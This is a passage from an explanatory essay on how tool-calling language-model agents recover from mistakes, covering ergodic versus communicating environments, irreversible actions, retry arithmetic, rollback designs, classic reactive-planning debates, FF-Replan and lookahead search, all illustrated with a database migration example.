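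An environment can be communicating without being ergodic. A lamp with two actions, "flip the switch" and "do nothing", is communicating because the agent can always get from light to dark and back. It isn't ergodic, because an agent that always does nothing never leaves its starting state. Almost no environment with tools is ergodic either, since an agent that makes only sensing calls never changes anything. Kambhampati's definition describes communicating environments, and so do most uses of "ergodic" in discussions of safe exploration.

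In economics, a process is ergodic if the average over a long time for one individual equals the average over many individuals at one moment. Baumann and colleagues use a betting game to show how a process can fail to be ergodic. A player stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round and ends up with almost nothing.

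An environment can satisfy one of the two senses but not the other. In the betting game, a long enough run of heads makes up any loss, so no toss is final, yet the averages differ. If every state brings the same reward, the averages agree however many dead ends the environment has.

People easily confuse the two senses of ergodicity because one irreversible event can break both, as a delivery robot in the same paper shows. The robot earns 100 points for a delivery and loses a point for every time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where the robot has a 1% chance of being destroyed on each trip. The safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80 points a trip, while the direct one averages about 89. Somebody who tested each route with a new robot every time would choose the direct one, but a single robot that kept using it would have only about a 37% chance of surviving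 100 trips.

### What retrying needs

Retrying requires only that the goal stay reachable from every state the agent may enter, not that the agent be able to get from any state to any other. Baumann and colleagues use a similar condition, that all states be "escapable".

Suppose the company in the database job adds a fourth tool, `restore`, which puts the original back on the old server from a backup. Because no tool removes the copy from the new server, the agent can never return to its exact starting state after the first `copy`, so the environment still isn't communicating. But some series of calls now leads to the goal from each of the six reachable states.

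In a finite environment where the goal can be reached from every state, even an agent that picks its calls at random will eventually reach it with probability 1. There is some number of steps N within which the agent has at least some probability ε > 0 of reaching the goal from any state. The probability that it has not reached the goal after k periods of N steps is therefore at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

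We can calculate how long that takes for the database job. In the table, we assume that the agent picks each available tool equally often, that an impossible call returns an error and changes nothing, and that the job ends when the agent reaches the goal.

| Current state | Chance of success without a backup | Average number of calls still needed with `restore` |
|---|---|---|
| Original only (the start) | 1/6 | 28 |
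| Original and unchecked copy | 1/3 | 20 |
| Original and checked copy | 2/3 | 12 |
| Unchecked copy only | 0 | 24 |
| No data on either server | 0 | 32 |

Without a backup, the random agent destroys or strands the data five times out of six. When there is a backup, it always completes the job, after 28 calls on average. A benchmark that recorded only completion would then give it the same perfect score as an agent that ran `copy`, `check` and `delete` in order.

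An agent with a little memory can wander more efficiently without making a plan. In 1990 Richard Korf published LRTA*, a search method in which the agent moves at each step to the neighbouring state with the lowest sum of the cost of the move and the estimated distance from there to the goal. It then updates the estimate for the state it is leaving. If it goes in a circle, the estimates along the circle rise until a way out looks better. *Windowed MAPF with Completeness Guarantees* (2024) restates the method's guarantee that the agent will reach the goal in a finite network of two-way moves where the goal is always reachable. The agent does this without ever looking more than one step ahead.

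A step limit can create dead ends even where every action can be undone. *Repairs for Whom?* includes a five-by-five grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door, take a gem and return within 30 steps. Stepping on a trap ends the episode, but wasting too many steps also makes the task impossible, and a program can compute exactly when that happens. *PACE* (2026) notes that in ALFWorld the agent can often retrieve a misplaced object, but every correction and every invalid command uses up a step. Theorists measure the size of a communicating environment by its diameter, which reflects how long an agent needs to get from one state to another in the worst case. If that takes 200 steps and the agent is allowed 50, it may run out of steps before it can undo a mistake.

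### How much a dead end costs

A simple formula shows how much the rare irreversible mistake matters. Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, hits a dead end with probability q, and otherwise leaves the agent able to start again. Let E be the chance that it eventually succeeds. It can succeed at once, or it can get another attempt with the same prospects as before, so

E = p + (1 − p − q)E

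and therefore E = p / (p + q).

An agent that succeeds on 30% of its attempts will always succeed in the end if none of its attempts hit a dead end (q = 0). If 2% of them do, its eventual success rate is 94%, and if 10% do, it is 75%. In the database job, the agent might have a 10% chance of deleting the original too early on each attempt, while most of its other mistakes, such as giving the wrong server name, only produce an error. Without a backup, it completes the job three times out of four. With a reliable backup, a premature deletion becomes another harmless mistake, and the same agent always completes the job without any improvement in its planning.

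The formula can also give the worse of two agents the higher final score. An agent that succeeds on 5% of its attempts will eventually finish every task if all its mistakes can be undone. An agent that succeeds on 60% but ruins the task on 20%, in an environment where some mistakes are permanent, will finish 75% of its tasks. Somebody comparing only the final scores would pick the wrong agent to trust with a real server. Limiting the number of attempts makes the comparison fairer. With ten attempts and no dead ends, an agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of finishing, and one that succeeds on 30% has a 97% chance.

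Real agents violate the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success. The agent with the dirty knife kept repeating what had failed, so its later attempts had almost no chance of succeeding, while Reflexion's notes were meant to make each trial better than the last. An agent can also try riskier actions after repeated failures, which makes dead ends more likely. The formula would need a separate q for each attempt to capture that.

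The same effect is stronger in long tasks. If every mistake is final, an agent with the 99% accuracy assumed earlier for the Tower of Hanoi completes 100 steps only about 37% of the time. If it can repair every mistake by retrying the step, it always finishes, in about 101 steps on average. If it can repair all but one in ten mistakes, it finishes 90% of the time. To do as well when every mistake is final, it would have to get 99.9% of its steps right. Making nine out of ten mistakes reversible therefore helps about as much as cutting the error rate by a factor of ten.

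This helps explain why experiments on acting one step at a time gave such different impressions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made every impossible action a dead end, while Göbel and colleagues made no mistake final. Blocksworld is also communicating, since an agent can turn any arrangement of blocks into any other. Even in that very forgiving setting, the model failed a third of the tasks.

### A lock that forgives every mistake

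Theorists use a combination lock to show that an environment can be extremely hard even when every mistake can be undone. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) describes a version in which the lock is a row of states, each with two possible actions. The right action moves the agent one state along, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent can always try again and can reach any state from any other.

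Suppose the lock has 20 steps and the agent chooses at random. Let Tₙ be the average number of steps it needs to make n right choices in a row. It must first make n − 1 right choices and then one more. Half the time that opens the lock, and half the time the agent is back at the start. So

Tₙ = Tₙ₋₁ + 1 + ½Tₙ

which simplifies to Tₙ = 2Tₙ₋₁ + 2. Since T₁ = 2, the solution is Tₙ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. For two steps this gives six, which matches the average that *Gambler's Ruin?* (2019) reports for tossing a coin until two heads come up in a row. For 20 steps it gives 2,097,150. At one call per second, the agent would need more than 24 days, and each further step in the lock would double the time.

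The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the example of a lock where one wrong action ends the attempt. An agent acting at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of opening a 20-step version in a single attempt. If wrong actions didn't end the attempt, the agent would be certain to open the lock eventually, but only if it could keep trying for a very long time.

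An agent that knows the code needs 20 steps. Without the code, an agent that notices each reset and remembers what it did can finish in 125 steps on average, about 17,000 times fewer than by guessing at random. At each new position it tries one action, and if that is wrong, it repeats the part of the code it has already found and takes the other action. If the agent can inspect the mechanism, it can work out the code in advance and needs only 20 steps.

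Feedback from the lock can make the task easier still. The lock in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) has a three-digit code with no repeated digits, which leaves 720 possibilities. After each digit, the agent learns whether that digit is in the right place, in the wrong place or not in the code at all, so a few guesses greatly narrow the possibilities. If an agent opens this lock quickly, it has drawn good conclusions from what it observed, but it hasn't necessarily compared possible futures.

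Kambhampati's argument therefore applies much more to eventual success than to quick success. In the database job with a backup, a random agent needs 28 calls on average. An agent that regularly needs three must be using something other than luck, such as a recipe from its training, look-ahead or a well-written tool description. Experimenters whose environments allow mistakes to be undone could report how many calls a random agent needs alongside their own agent's count. That would show how much the environment contributed, although it wouldn't separate look-ahead from recall.

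### What the agent can observe and safely repeat

An agent can recover from a mistake only if it knows it has made one. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), agents practised in simulations of the game ALFWorld, with a language model predicting the result of each command. One agent had to put two tissue boxes on a coffee table, and at turn 17 it used an unsupported command, to which the real game responds "Nothing happens". A simulation based on simple prompting accepted the command, and the agent carried on consistently in a world that no longer matched the game. A more careful simulation reported the failure, and the agent found the right command and finished the task. When the researchers replayed both series of actions in the real game, only the second worked. This is a single episode, but the task and the agent's mistake were the same in both simulations, and the report of the failure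 decided the outcome.

More often, an agent sees only part of the state, or sees it late. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that the usual agent loop works well when the current observation is enough to decide the next action, and cites earlier tests in which performance dropped steeply once observations were noisy or delayed. It attributes the problem to using a growing transcript in place of a summary of everything the history implies about the present state. In the database job, an agent might receive an old status report after a new copy has finished. To interpret the report correctly, the agent has to remember which copy it describes.

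Repeating the same call makes sense only if the failure is random. If a connection fails at random one time in five, three tries will all fail less than 1% of the time. If the call fails because the agent gave the wrong server name, every retry will fail too. A bare error message looks the same in both cases. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) makes a similar point about software, where an unexpected result may come from using a function incorrectly or from a fault in the function itself. An agent needs to find out which before it can correct the problem. It doesn't have to investigate if the error is specific, such as "no copy found on the new server".

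Randomness also changes what a good plan is. When every action has one predictable outcome, a plan either works or doesn't. When outcomes vary, a plan has some probability of reaching the goal without failing or getting stuck, which Kambhampati's tutorial calls its robustness. A plan that usually works may be fine if the agent can try again, but a poor choice if it can't.

Some calls are dangerous to repeat even when each one works correctly. A blog post on tianpan.co (2026) describes a payment request that times out after the payment has gone through. The agent receives an error, tries again and charges the customer twice. An email tool can send the same message twice for the same reason. The post recommends that the agent recheck the state before it acts, in this case by checking whether the first payment exists.

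Programmers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. An idempotent operation may still be irreversible. Deleting a file is idempotent because a second deletion changes nothing, but the first may be permanent. Creating a draft document is usually reversible but not idempotent, because every repetition creates another draft. In the database job, repeating `copy` never loses data, but it replaces a checked copy with an unchecked one, so an agent that repeats it out of caution has to run `check` again.

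### Learning by trial where some mistakes are final

A learning agent could avoid dead ends if it knew where they were, but it can't safely find them by trial and error, because it may enter one and be unable to leave. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming a communicating environment, in which every state can be reached from every other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them properly. They proposed a definition of safe exploration based on ergodicity, roughly that the agent should always be able to return. They proved that restricting an agent to all and only the policies that are safe under this definition is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Their algorithm instead searches a smaller set of safe policies,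 which guarantees safety but may miss the best way to explore. They tested it on a simulated exploration of Martian terrain.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a more general negative result about strongly asymptotically optimal agents. In any environment a computer could simulate, such an agent's expected future reward gets ever closer to the best it could achieve from its current situation. They proved that for any event, the agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or reach a point after which it no longer can. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will be either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated. If the event is the deletion of a company's only database, the agent will eventually delete the database or lose the ability to.

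The proof has two main steps. First, an agent guaranteed to do well in every possible environment must keep trying every course of action, infinitely often, because any course it gave up on would lead to much higher rewards in some environment. Second, if the agent keeps getting and taking opportunities to cause an event, each with at least some fixed chance of success, the event will eventually happen. The theorem also needs an assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven, that the agent can't reach a situation with almost maximal rewards for ever. An agent in such a situation could safely stop exploring.

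The definition of optimality compares the agent with the best possible behaviour from its current position, so an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal because no agent could do better from there. A guarantee of optimal behaviour in the long run therefore doesn't protect against irreversible mistakes along the way.

The theorem assumes an infinite future and an agent that can't rule out any computable environment in advance, so it doesn't imply that tool-calling agents will eventually delete everything. A language model already knows a great deal from its training, and it doesn't need to delete a database to find out what deletion does. But the theorem does show that trial and error can't generally replace such knowledge. When some mistakes can't be undone, an agent has to learn about them from descriptions, from other people's experience or by working out the consequences in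 advance.

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent, Mentee, that learns from a mentor instead of exploring by itself. It is more likely to let the mentor choose its actions when it expects to learn a lot from them. They proved that in the long run Mentee performs at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a simple environment with dead ends and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and existing agents that explore for themselves. But the guarantee depends on the mentor, so if the mentor sometimes deletes databases without checking the copy, Mentee isn't guaranteed to do any better.

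### Undoing actions and asking for help

Developers can try to make more of an agent's mistakes reversible instead of teaching it to avoid every one. Database designers have done this for decades. *POLAR* (2026) traces one approach for language-model agents to the Saga pattern of 1987, in which every step of a long job has a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. SagaLLM has a model write these actions when it sets up the workflow. In the database job, the compensating action for `copy` removes the copy from the new server. There isn't one for `delete` unless somebody made a backup first.

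Another approach is to save both the agent's context and the state of the world at intervals, and return to them when something goes wrong. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that developers can always roll back the context, since it is only text, but can roll back the world only as far as the agent's actions allow. If they restore only the context, the agent may forget that it has already sent an email and send it again, while correcting only the context doesn't bring back deleted files. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that even when developers restore the world, notes the agent made beforehand may describe a state that no longer exists.

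*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records matching checkpoints of the context and the environment, and lets the agent resume from one with information about its failed attempts. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) lets agents in ALFWorld rewind in a similar way. The agents are told in the prompt that every task is solvable and that they must not give up. This is reasonable in a game where every task can be solved, but an agent that learned never to give up could waste a lot of effort on impossible tasks elsewhere. Since ALFWorld has no irreversible actions, rewinding mainly saves steps there. It matters more in environments with dead ends, provided the system can restore everything the agent changed.

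To decide when to take precautions, an agent or its software has to distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones. Reinforcement-learning researchers have trained agents to estimate reversibility. *POLAR* lists several methods, including one that learns how likely one event is to come before another. If an agent has often seen a whole glass become a broken one and never the reverse, it can infer that breaking a glass is probably irreversible. *POLAR* itself uses a formal description of how the tools relate to each other to look for a sequence of calls that would undo a proposed call. It rejects the proposed call if that call's reversibility score is too low.

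*Can You Undo It?* (2026) would instead have developers declare a reversibility class for each tool call, which a program can read without searching for an inverse. It treats disclosure separately, because deleting a message doesn't make the person who read it forget it. The class also depends on how a company has set up its systems, since a deletion may be final on one server and easy to reverse on another. Li (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, classifies whole types of task in a similar way. Li lists actions as reversible when a model writes code or reasons in text, and irreversible in a dialogue with a person. Web navigation and tasks with tools are listed as "maybe", so whether their actions can be undone has to be determined from the particular tools.

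When an agent gets stuck anyway, it may still be able to ask a person for help. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) showed how much ordinary experiments depend on such help without mentioning it. A typical simulation resets the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps. For a real robot, each reset might require a person to walk over and fetch an object that the robot has pushed out of reach. When the researchers made resets rarer, both standard methods and methods designed to work without resets struggled and often got stuck. For environments with irreversible states, the researchers allow the agent to request an intervention.

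The retry formula shows how much such help improves the success rate. If somebody can rescue the agent from a share r of its dead ends, q becomes q(1 − r). With p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, a helper who succeeds four times out of five raises the eventual success rate from 75% to 94%. But this works only if somebody can repair the damage. If the agent has deleted the only copy of a database, it needed to ask for help before the call, and so to recognise beforehand that the call could make the goal unreachable.

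## Replanning after each surprise

An agent that asks for help before a dangerous call has to consider the call's consequences in advance. A simpler agent follows whatever plan looks shortest and makes another one when something goes wrong. Planning researchers were already arguing in the 1980s about how well such replanning can work and whether sensible action needs plans at all.

### Acting without a plan

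In 1987 Philip Agre and David Chapman, then at MIT, wrote a program that played the video game Pengo, in which a penguin kills hostile bees by kicking ice cubes at them. *Pengi* (1987), their paper on the program, reports that it showed complex, "apparently planful" activity without an explicit model of the world.

A later paper, *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988), describes a position in which no ice cube is in line with the bee. The penguin can kick one cube so that it stops against another, in line with the bee, then walk round and kick the first cube again. A planner would list this as four steps, and the program executing the plan would take the fourth step because it had finished the third. Pengi has no such list. Its visual system repeatedly searches the screen for useful patterns, and each pattern triggers an action. The two-cube pattern sends the penguin to the first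 cube. Once that cube has stopped in line with the bee, a simpler pattern triggers the final kick. If the bee moves away, the pattern disappears and Pengi does something else.

Pengi's designers did much of the looking ahead themselves. They first imagined common situations in the game, then wired in responses to them. In situations for which they hadn't wired in a response, Pengi regularly did silly things.

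Agre and Chapman objected to treating a plan as a program for a simple machine to execute, because such plans take a lot of computation to construct, need too much detail and fail when the world changes unexpectedly. They also weren't satisfied with making a new plan after each failure, which they compared to changing a car's direction only after it has hit something.

They preferred to think of a plan as communication that its user has to interpret. Three people who didn't know Agre's neighbourhood found the subway station, about three blocks away, from a single sentence of directions. The sentence didn't mention that a fence forced a detour or that one street had no sign where they needed it. The walkers worked these things out when they got there.

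The to-do list that a coding agent writes with `update_plan` is a plan in this sense. The model has to interpret the list again at each call, and no program executes it. This complicates the test by Oota and colleagues, which measures whether an agent's actions follow its declared plan in order. Agre and Chapman filmed people playing arcade games together and found that when one player said "Turn left!", the other usually didn't turn left immediately. She might first turn right to shoot a monster that would otherwise attack from behind, and a viewer would still agree that she had followed the instruction. An agent that departs from its list may also be using it sensibly.

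Agre and Chapman didn't think plans were useless. They accepted that many activities require them, and that a harder version of Pengo might too.

### The size of a universal plan

In 1987, Marcel Schoppers proposed the universal plan, a different way to avoid planning on the spot. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* describes it as a function from states to actions. Before each step, the agent observes the current state and looks up the action for it in a table. An unexpected event needs no special treatment, because the table also has an entry for the resulting state. The table for the database job would need at most six entries.

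Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that the table must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain. A simple case shows the counting argument behind this objection. An agent with *n* yes-or-no sensors has 2ⁿ possible readings, and if it has two actions, there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible universal plans. A description of *k* bits can distinguish at most 2ᵏ plans, so most plans need about 2ⁿ bits, even when compressed. For 100 sensors, that is about 10³⁰ bits. Ginsberg concluded that an agent can't go straight from sensing to acting, but has to think in between.

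Schoppers (*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, 1989) replied that a universal plan stores reactions to whole classes of situations, which saves time but uses more memory. He thought relying entirely on either time or memory was undesirable, but defended using more memory than Ginsberg would allow.

Ginsberg had also applied his criticism to Pengi. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that by the same argument vision would be impossible, because seeing would require a circuit that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The argument is about arbitrary functions, but the functions real tasks require have a lot of structure.

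To show this, Chapman took up the problem of stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which Ginsberg had suggested was unsuitable for universal plans. His program, Blockhead, solves a more general version of the problem, copying any stack it is shown. With 45 blocks there are about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, yet Blockhead's central circuit has only 152 logic gates. It keeps its place with five markers on the image, such as one on the next block to copy and one on top of the new stack. To dig out a block, it moves whatever is on top to the table without identifying it. Most differences between the arrangements therefore don't affect what it does.

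Blockhead shows that a huge number of states doesn't always require a huge table. But a simple procedure always works for copying a stack, and Chapman called the problem trivial. In Sokoban, whether a push is safe can depend on boxes elsewhere on the board, so a few markers are unlikely to be enough. Chapman conceded that Pengi's design was not good at solving problems, although he thought planners were equally bad at "leading lives".

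*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) later distinguished two kinds of system that the debate had treated as one. Pure reactive plans specify an action for every situation, while caching reactive plans cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Agre went on to study where the helpful structure comes from. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, he and Horswill point out that agents maintain some of it themselves through their habits and conventions. For example, a company that backs up its servers every night makes the database job easier for any agent.

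A language model resembles a universal plan in that its weights, which are usually fixed while it works, determine how it responds to any transcript. It has far too few weights to store a separate answer for every possible transcript, so it has to exploit structure. If it reasons before each call, as in ReAct, it does some of the thinking that Ginsberg said must come between looking and leaping. His argument therefore casts doubt on agents that react without reasoning, but not on all agents that choose one call at a time.

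### How FF-Replan works

Chapman also rejected systems that combined a classical planner with a reactive one, because he thought planning took too much computation and reactive systems didn't look far enough ahead. By 2004 planners had become much faster, and one of the simplest possible combinations won the first international competition for planning in worlds with random events. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) explains how it worked.

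In these tasks, an action can have several outcomes with known probabilities. For example, a robot that tries to pick up a block may drop it on the table. FF-Replan removes this randomness from the problem and plans with FF, a fast classical planner.

1. Before acting, it converts the task into a deterministic one, in which every action has exactly one outcome.
2. FF searches for a complete plan from the current state to the goal.
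3. FF-Replan simulates the plan in the deterministic task and stores each state it expects to pass through, together with the action planned for that state.
4. It takes the first action in the real task and receives the state that actually results.
5. If that state is in the table, it takes the stored action. If not, it goes back to step 2 and plans from the new state.

The loop ends when it reaches the goal or runs out of time.

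Yoon and colleagues tried two ways of removing the randomness. The version that won the competition keeps only the most likely outcome of each action, so in its simplified world the robot never drops a block. A later version keeps every outcome by turning each one into a separate action. The planner can then choose between actions such as "pick up the block successfully" and "drop the block on the table", as if the robot could control which one happened.

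### The 2004 competition

The competition gave each planner 15 minutes per problem to make up to 30 attempts. The winning version of FF-Replan reached the goal in 414 of 600 attempts. mGPT, the best competing planner that used neither human hints nor learning, reached it in 256. The table shows how much the results varied by problem type.

| Type of problem | Attempts | FF-Replan, most likely outcome | FF-Replan, all outcomes | Best other entrant |
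|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld with blocks that may slip | 270 | 210 | 270 | 270 |
| Deliveries that may go to the wrong city | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Air travel in which each step rarely succeeds | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Driving with punctures, help available | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Driving with punctures, no help | 30 | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with risky double moves | 30 | 0 | 11 | 17 |
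| Blocksworld with exploding blocks | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

*Number of attempts that reached the goal. Yoon and colleagues ran the all-outcomes version after the competition.*

The entrant that matched or beat FF-Replan in the first two rows used human-supplied knowledge and solved nothing in the other five. FF-Replan did well in these two domains because a slip or a wrong turn leaves the goal about as reachable as before. Its 60 failed attempts in Blocksworld were on two large problems, and Yoon and colleagues think FF was too slow on them.

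The air travel result has a different cause. In that problem, each stage of the journey ends with an action that usually does nothing and has to be repeated until it works. If the planner keeps only the most likely outcome, the action never works in the simplified task, which then has no solution. When FF-Replan kept all the outcomes, it repeated the action as needed and solved the problem on every attempt.

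The last three rows involve dead ends. In the exploding version of Blocksworld, putting down a block may set it off and destroy whatever is underneath. The best strategy is to make the block explode before building the tower, by repeatedly putting it down on a block that isn't needed. A planner would choose this strategy only if it took the danger into account. But the planners that did reason about probabilities also failed every attempt, so modelling a danger isn't enough if the planner can't finish its calculations.

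FF-Replan didn't officially enter the 2006 competition, but when Yoon and colleagues ran the all-outcomes version on the competition's problems, it succeeded in about 77% of attempts, against 54% for the official winner. They explained that most of the problems didn't test the real difficulties of planning under uncertainty, and suggested that organisers use a replanner to help design problems on which replanners do badly.

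### When replanning loses

Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux worked out what such problems have in common. In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (2007), they called a problem "probabilistically interesting" if a planner loses crucial information by making it deterministic. A blog post by treszkai (2018), *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, summarises their conditions informally:

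- More than one route leads from the start to the goal.
- The agent's choice of action affects which route it takes, so the difference isn't only luck.
- The problem has a dead end that is avoidable, but not trivially so. At some point on the way to the goal, one action is more likely than another to lead to the dead end, although both could still lead to the goal.

Replanning does badly when a risky action is also a possible way to succeed. If the risky action could never lead to the goal, even a simple planner would have no reason to choose it. And if every action were equally risky, planning ahead couldn't reduce the risk.

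Suppose, for example, that a car takes a short road with two stops before the destination and has a 0.5 chance of a puncture on reaching each one. Neither stop has a spare tyre, and the car carries none. The journey succeeds only if the car avoids a puncture at both stops, so its probability of success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A longer road has four stops with the same chance of a puncture at each, but every stop has a spare, so the journey always succeeds.

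A replanner that ignores punctures takes the short road because it needs three drives instead of five. Three times out of four it gets a puncture, detects the unexpected state and searches for a new plan, but finds none because none exists. Replanning works only if the goal can still be reached, so here the replanner needed to account for punctures before setting off.

Offering the planner every outcome doesn't help, because its plan can assume a drive to each stop without a puncture. Little and Thiébaux also considered a more careful method, which gives each outcome a weight equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total weight is the single most probable series of events that reaches the goal.

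The careful method works in the example of a person stuck on a roof, who can either call for someone to put the ladder back or climb down with a 40% chance of a fatal fall. It assigns a penalty of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 to a successful climb and 0 to calling for help, which is certain to work, so the planner selects the call. The other two methods select the climb.

On the roads, however, the careful method also fails.

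| What the planner compares | Short road | Long road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of drives, ignoring punctures | 3 | 5 | Short |
| Number of drives, choosing every outcome | 3 | 5 | Short |
| Most probable single series of events | 1/4 | 1/16 | Short |
| Total probability of arriving | 1/4 | 1 | Long |

On the long road, a puncture can occur at each of the four stops, which gives 16 possible sequences of events, each with probability 1/16. All of them end at the destination, but the planner considers only one at a time, so it can't determine that the long road is certain to succeed.

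The 2004 competition included a similar problem (the fifth row of the earlier table), with spare tyres on only one of two routes. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 attempts, while another planner reached it every time. *Tireworld* describes a different version of the domain, in which the driver can call for roadside help at a cost of 100, while every other action costs 1. A replanner then always arrives, because no puncture in the example ends the trip. But if a call repairs the tyre, the short road costs 103 on average. The long road costs about 9, counting one action to load each spare and another to fit it.

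### Plans that allow for failure

A planner can deal with uncertainty by planning for bad outcomes too. It then produces a policy that specifies an action for every state it might lead to, and researchers classify such policies by how much they guarantee. A weak plan reaches the goal if the outcomes are favourable. A strong plan reaches it within a limited number of steps whatever happens. A strong cyclic plan may revisit states, but from every state it can lead to, following the plan can still reach the goal.

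In the road example, taking the short route is a weak plan, while taking the long route and changing the tyre after every puncture is a strong one. The earlier database policy, which copies again after every mismatch, is a strong cyclic plan because no fixed number of copies is certain to be enough.

A strong cyclic plan guarantees eventual success only under an assumption called fairness, which means that if the agent keeps taking the same action in the same state forever, every possible outcome of that action will keep occurring. Random transmission errors satisfy this assumption, but a full disk violates it. The plan's description lists "complete copy" as a possible outcome, but every copy on this server will be cut short, so the agent will repeat the job endlessly.

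FF-Replan makes a weak plan each time, assuming favourable outcomes. With all outcomes available, every action it chooses could lead to the goal, but it doesn't check what happens if the action turns out differently. In a world without dead ends, it can often achieve the same result as a strong cyclic plan with much less calculation, but it can't on the short road.

### How an agent loop differs from FF-Replan

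A tool-calling agent and FF-Replan both act, observe the result and change course when something unexpected happens, but they do this with very different components.

| Part | FF-Replan | Tool-calling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of actions | A correct description of every outcome, supplied with the task | Tool descriptions and knowledge from training, either of which may be wrong |
| Knowledge of the current state | The full state after every action | The results of the calls it has made |
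| Choice of action | A complete search for a plan in the simplified task | Whatever the model computes or writes before the call |
| Noticing a surprise | A program looks up the new state in the table | The model has to notice a conflict with what it expected |
| When no plan exists | With all outcomes available, it stops choosing actions | The model may carry on, or wrongly give up |

Agents that don't prepare for every contingency resemble FF-Replan, which beat planners designed to do so. So if an agent doesn't write down what it would do after each possible error, that is weak evidence that it can't plan.

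The similarity also supports the sceptics' complaint about forgiving environments, since a planner that ignored all risk won a competition meant to test planning under uncertainty.

An agent that recovers from errors may not be replanning. Each time FF-Replan reaches a new state, it searches for an entire route to the goal, so it compares possible futures, though it assumes unrealistically lucky outcomes. An agent that gets an error and tries another call may be doing the same, or it may be following a familiar rule such as "if a file is missing, list the directory". Pengi also changed course when its situation changed, and it had no plan to revise. A test would need a surprise that makes the rest of the old plan useless but leaves an unfamiliar route open, so that repeating the call or applying a standard fix would fail.

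FF-Replan never had to detect surprises itself, because the competition's server sent it the exact state after every action. Daneshi and colleagues identify detecting them as a central problem for systems that direct language-model agents, because an agent's report on the state of the world may be wrong. If the report is false, the replanner will make a plan that suits the reported situation rather than the actual one.

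For the same reason, FF-Replan never has to decide whether to gather information. In the database job, suppose `copy` sometimes produces an incomplete copy without reporting it, and the goal is simply a complete copy on the new server and nothing on the old one. In FF-Replan's simplified task, `copy` would always work and `check` would change nothing, so the shortest plan would be to copy and then delete. If a copy was incomplete, FF-Replan would delete the original before receiving any sign of the problem.

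A language model can do better here, although it has neither a correct model of the tools nor a complete search. It may have read that transfers can fail, or that careful administrators verify a copy before deleting the original, and it can use this knowledge without knowing the probability of failure. FF-Replan discards this kind of information by design. But the model may run `check` only because migration guides usually include it, without considering what would happen if it didn't.

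## Looking ahead before acting

The process test is whether an agent looks ahead, for example by working out what would happen if it skipped `check`. It could do this in the reasoning it writes before a call. A separate search program could instead prompt the model to predict the results of several possible calls, then compare the predictions. Look-ahead could also happen in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token, without appearing in the text.

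Written reasoning is easy to read, but it may not match the computation that produced the agent's choice. A search program compares possible futures by design, so the open question is whether the predictions are right. Activations are the hardest to interpret, and most experiments on them study words rather than actions.

### One step of a search

Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, use the model for three jobs. It proposes a few actions, simulates the result of each, and estimates how much reward can still follow from there. The program combines the answers into a score for each action:

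Q(o, a) = r′ − λ + γV(o′)

Here o is the current observation, a is the action, and o′ and r′ are the predicted next observation and immediate reward. V(o′) is the estimate of future reward, λ is a small penalty for every step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose `copy` has just finished in the database job, so the original and an unchecked copy both exist. Completing the job earns a reward of 1, λ is 0.1, and γ is 0.9.

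| Proposed call | Predicted result | r′ | V(o′) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `check` | Original and checked copy | 0 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| `copy` | Original and unchecked copy | 0 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| `delete` | Unchecked copy only | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

After `check`, one more call finishes the job, so the remaining value is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. After a premature `delete`, the program can no longer reach the goal, so the remaining value is 0. The program therefore runs `check`.

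If the model wrongly assumes that `copy` verifies its own output, it predicts that `delete` will leave a checked copy on the new server and nothing on the old one, which is the goal. The score for `delete` becomes 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the highest of the three, so the program deletes the original and leaves only an unchecked copy. The program calculated the scores correctly, but the predicted result of `delete` was wrong. A deeper search wouldn't have helped, because the job was already finished in the simulation.

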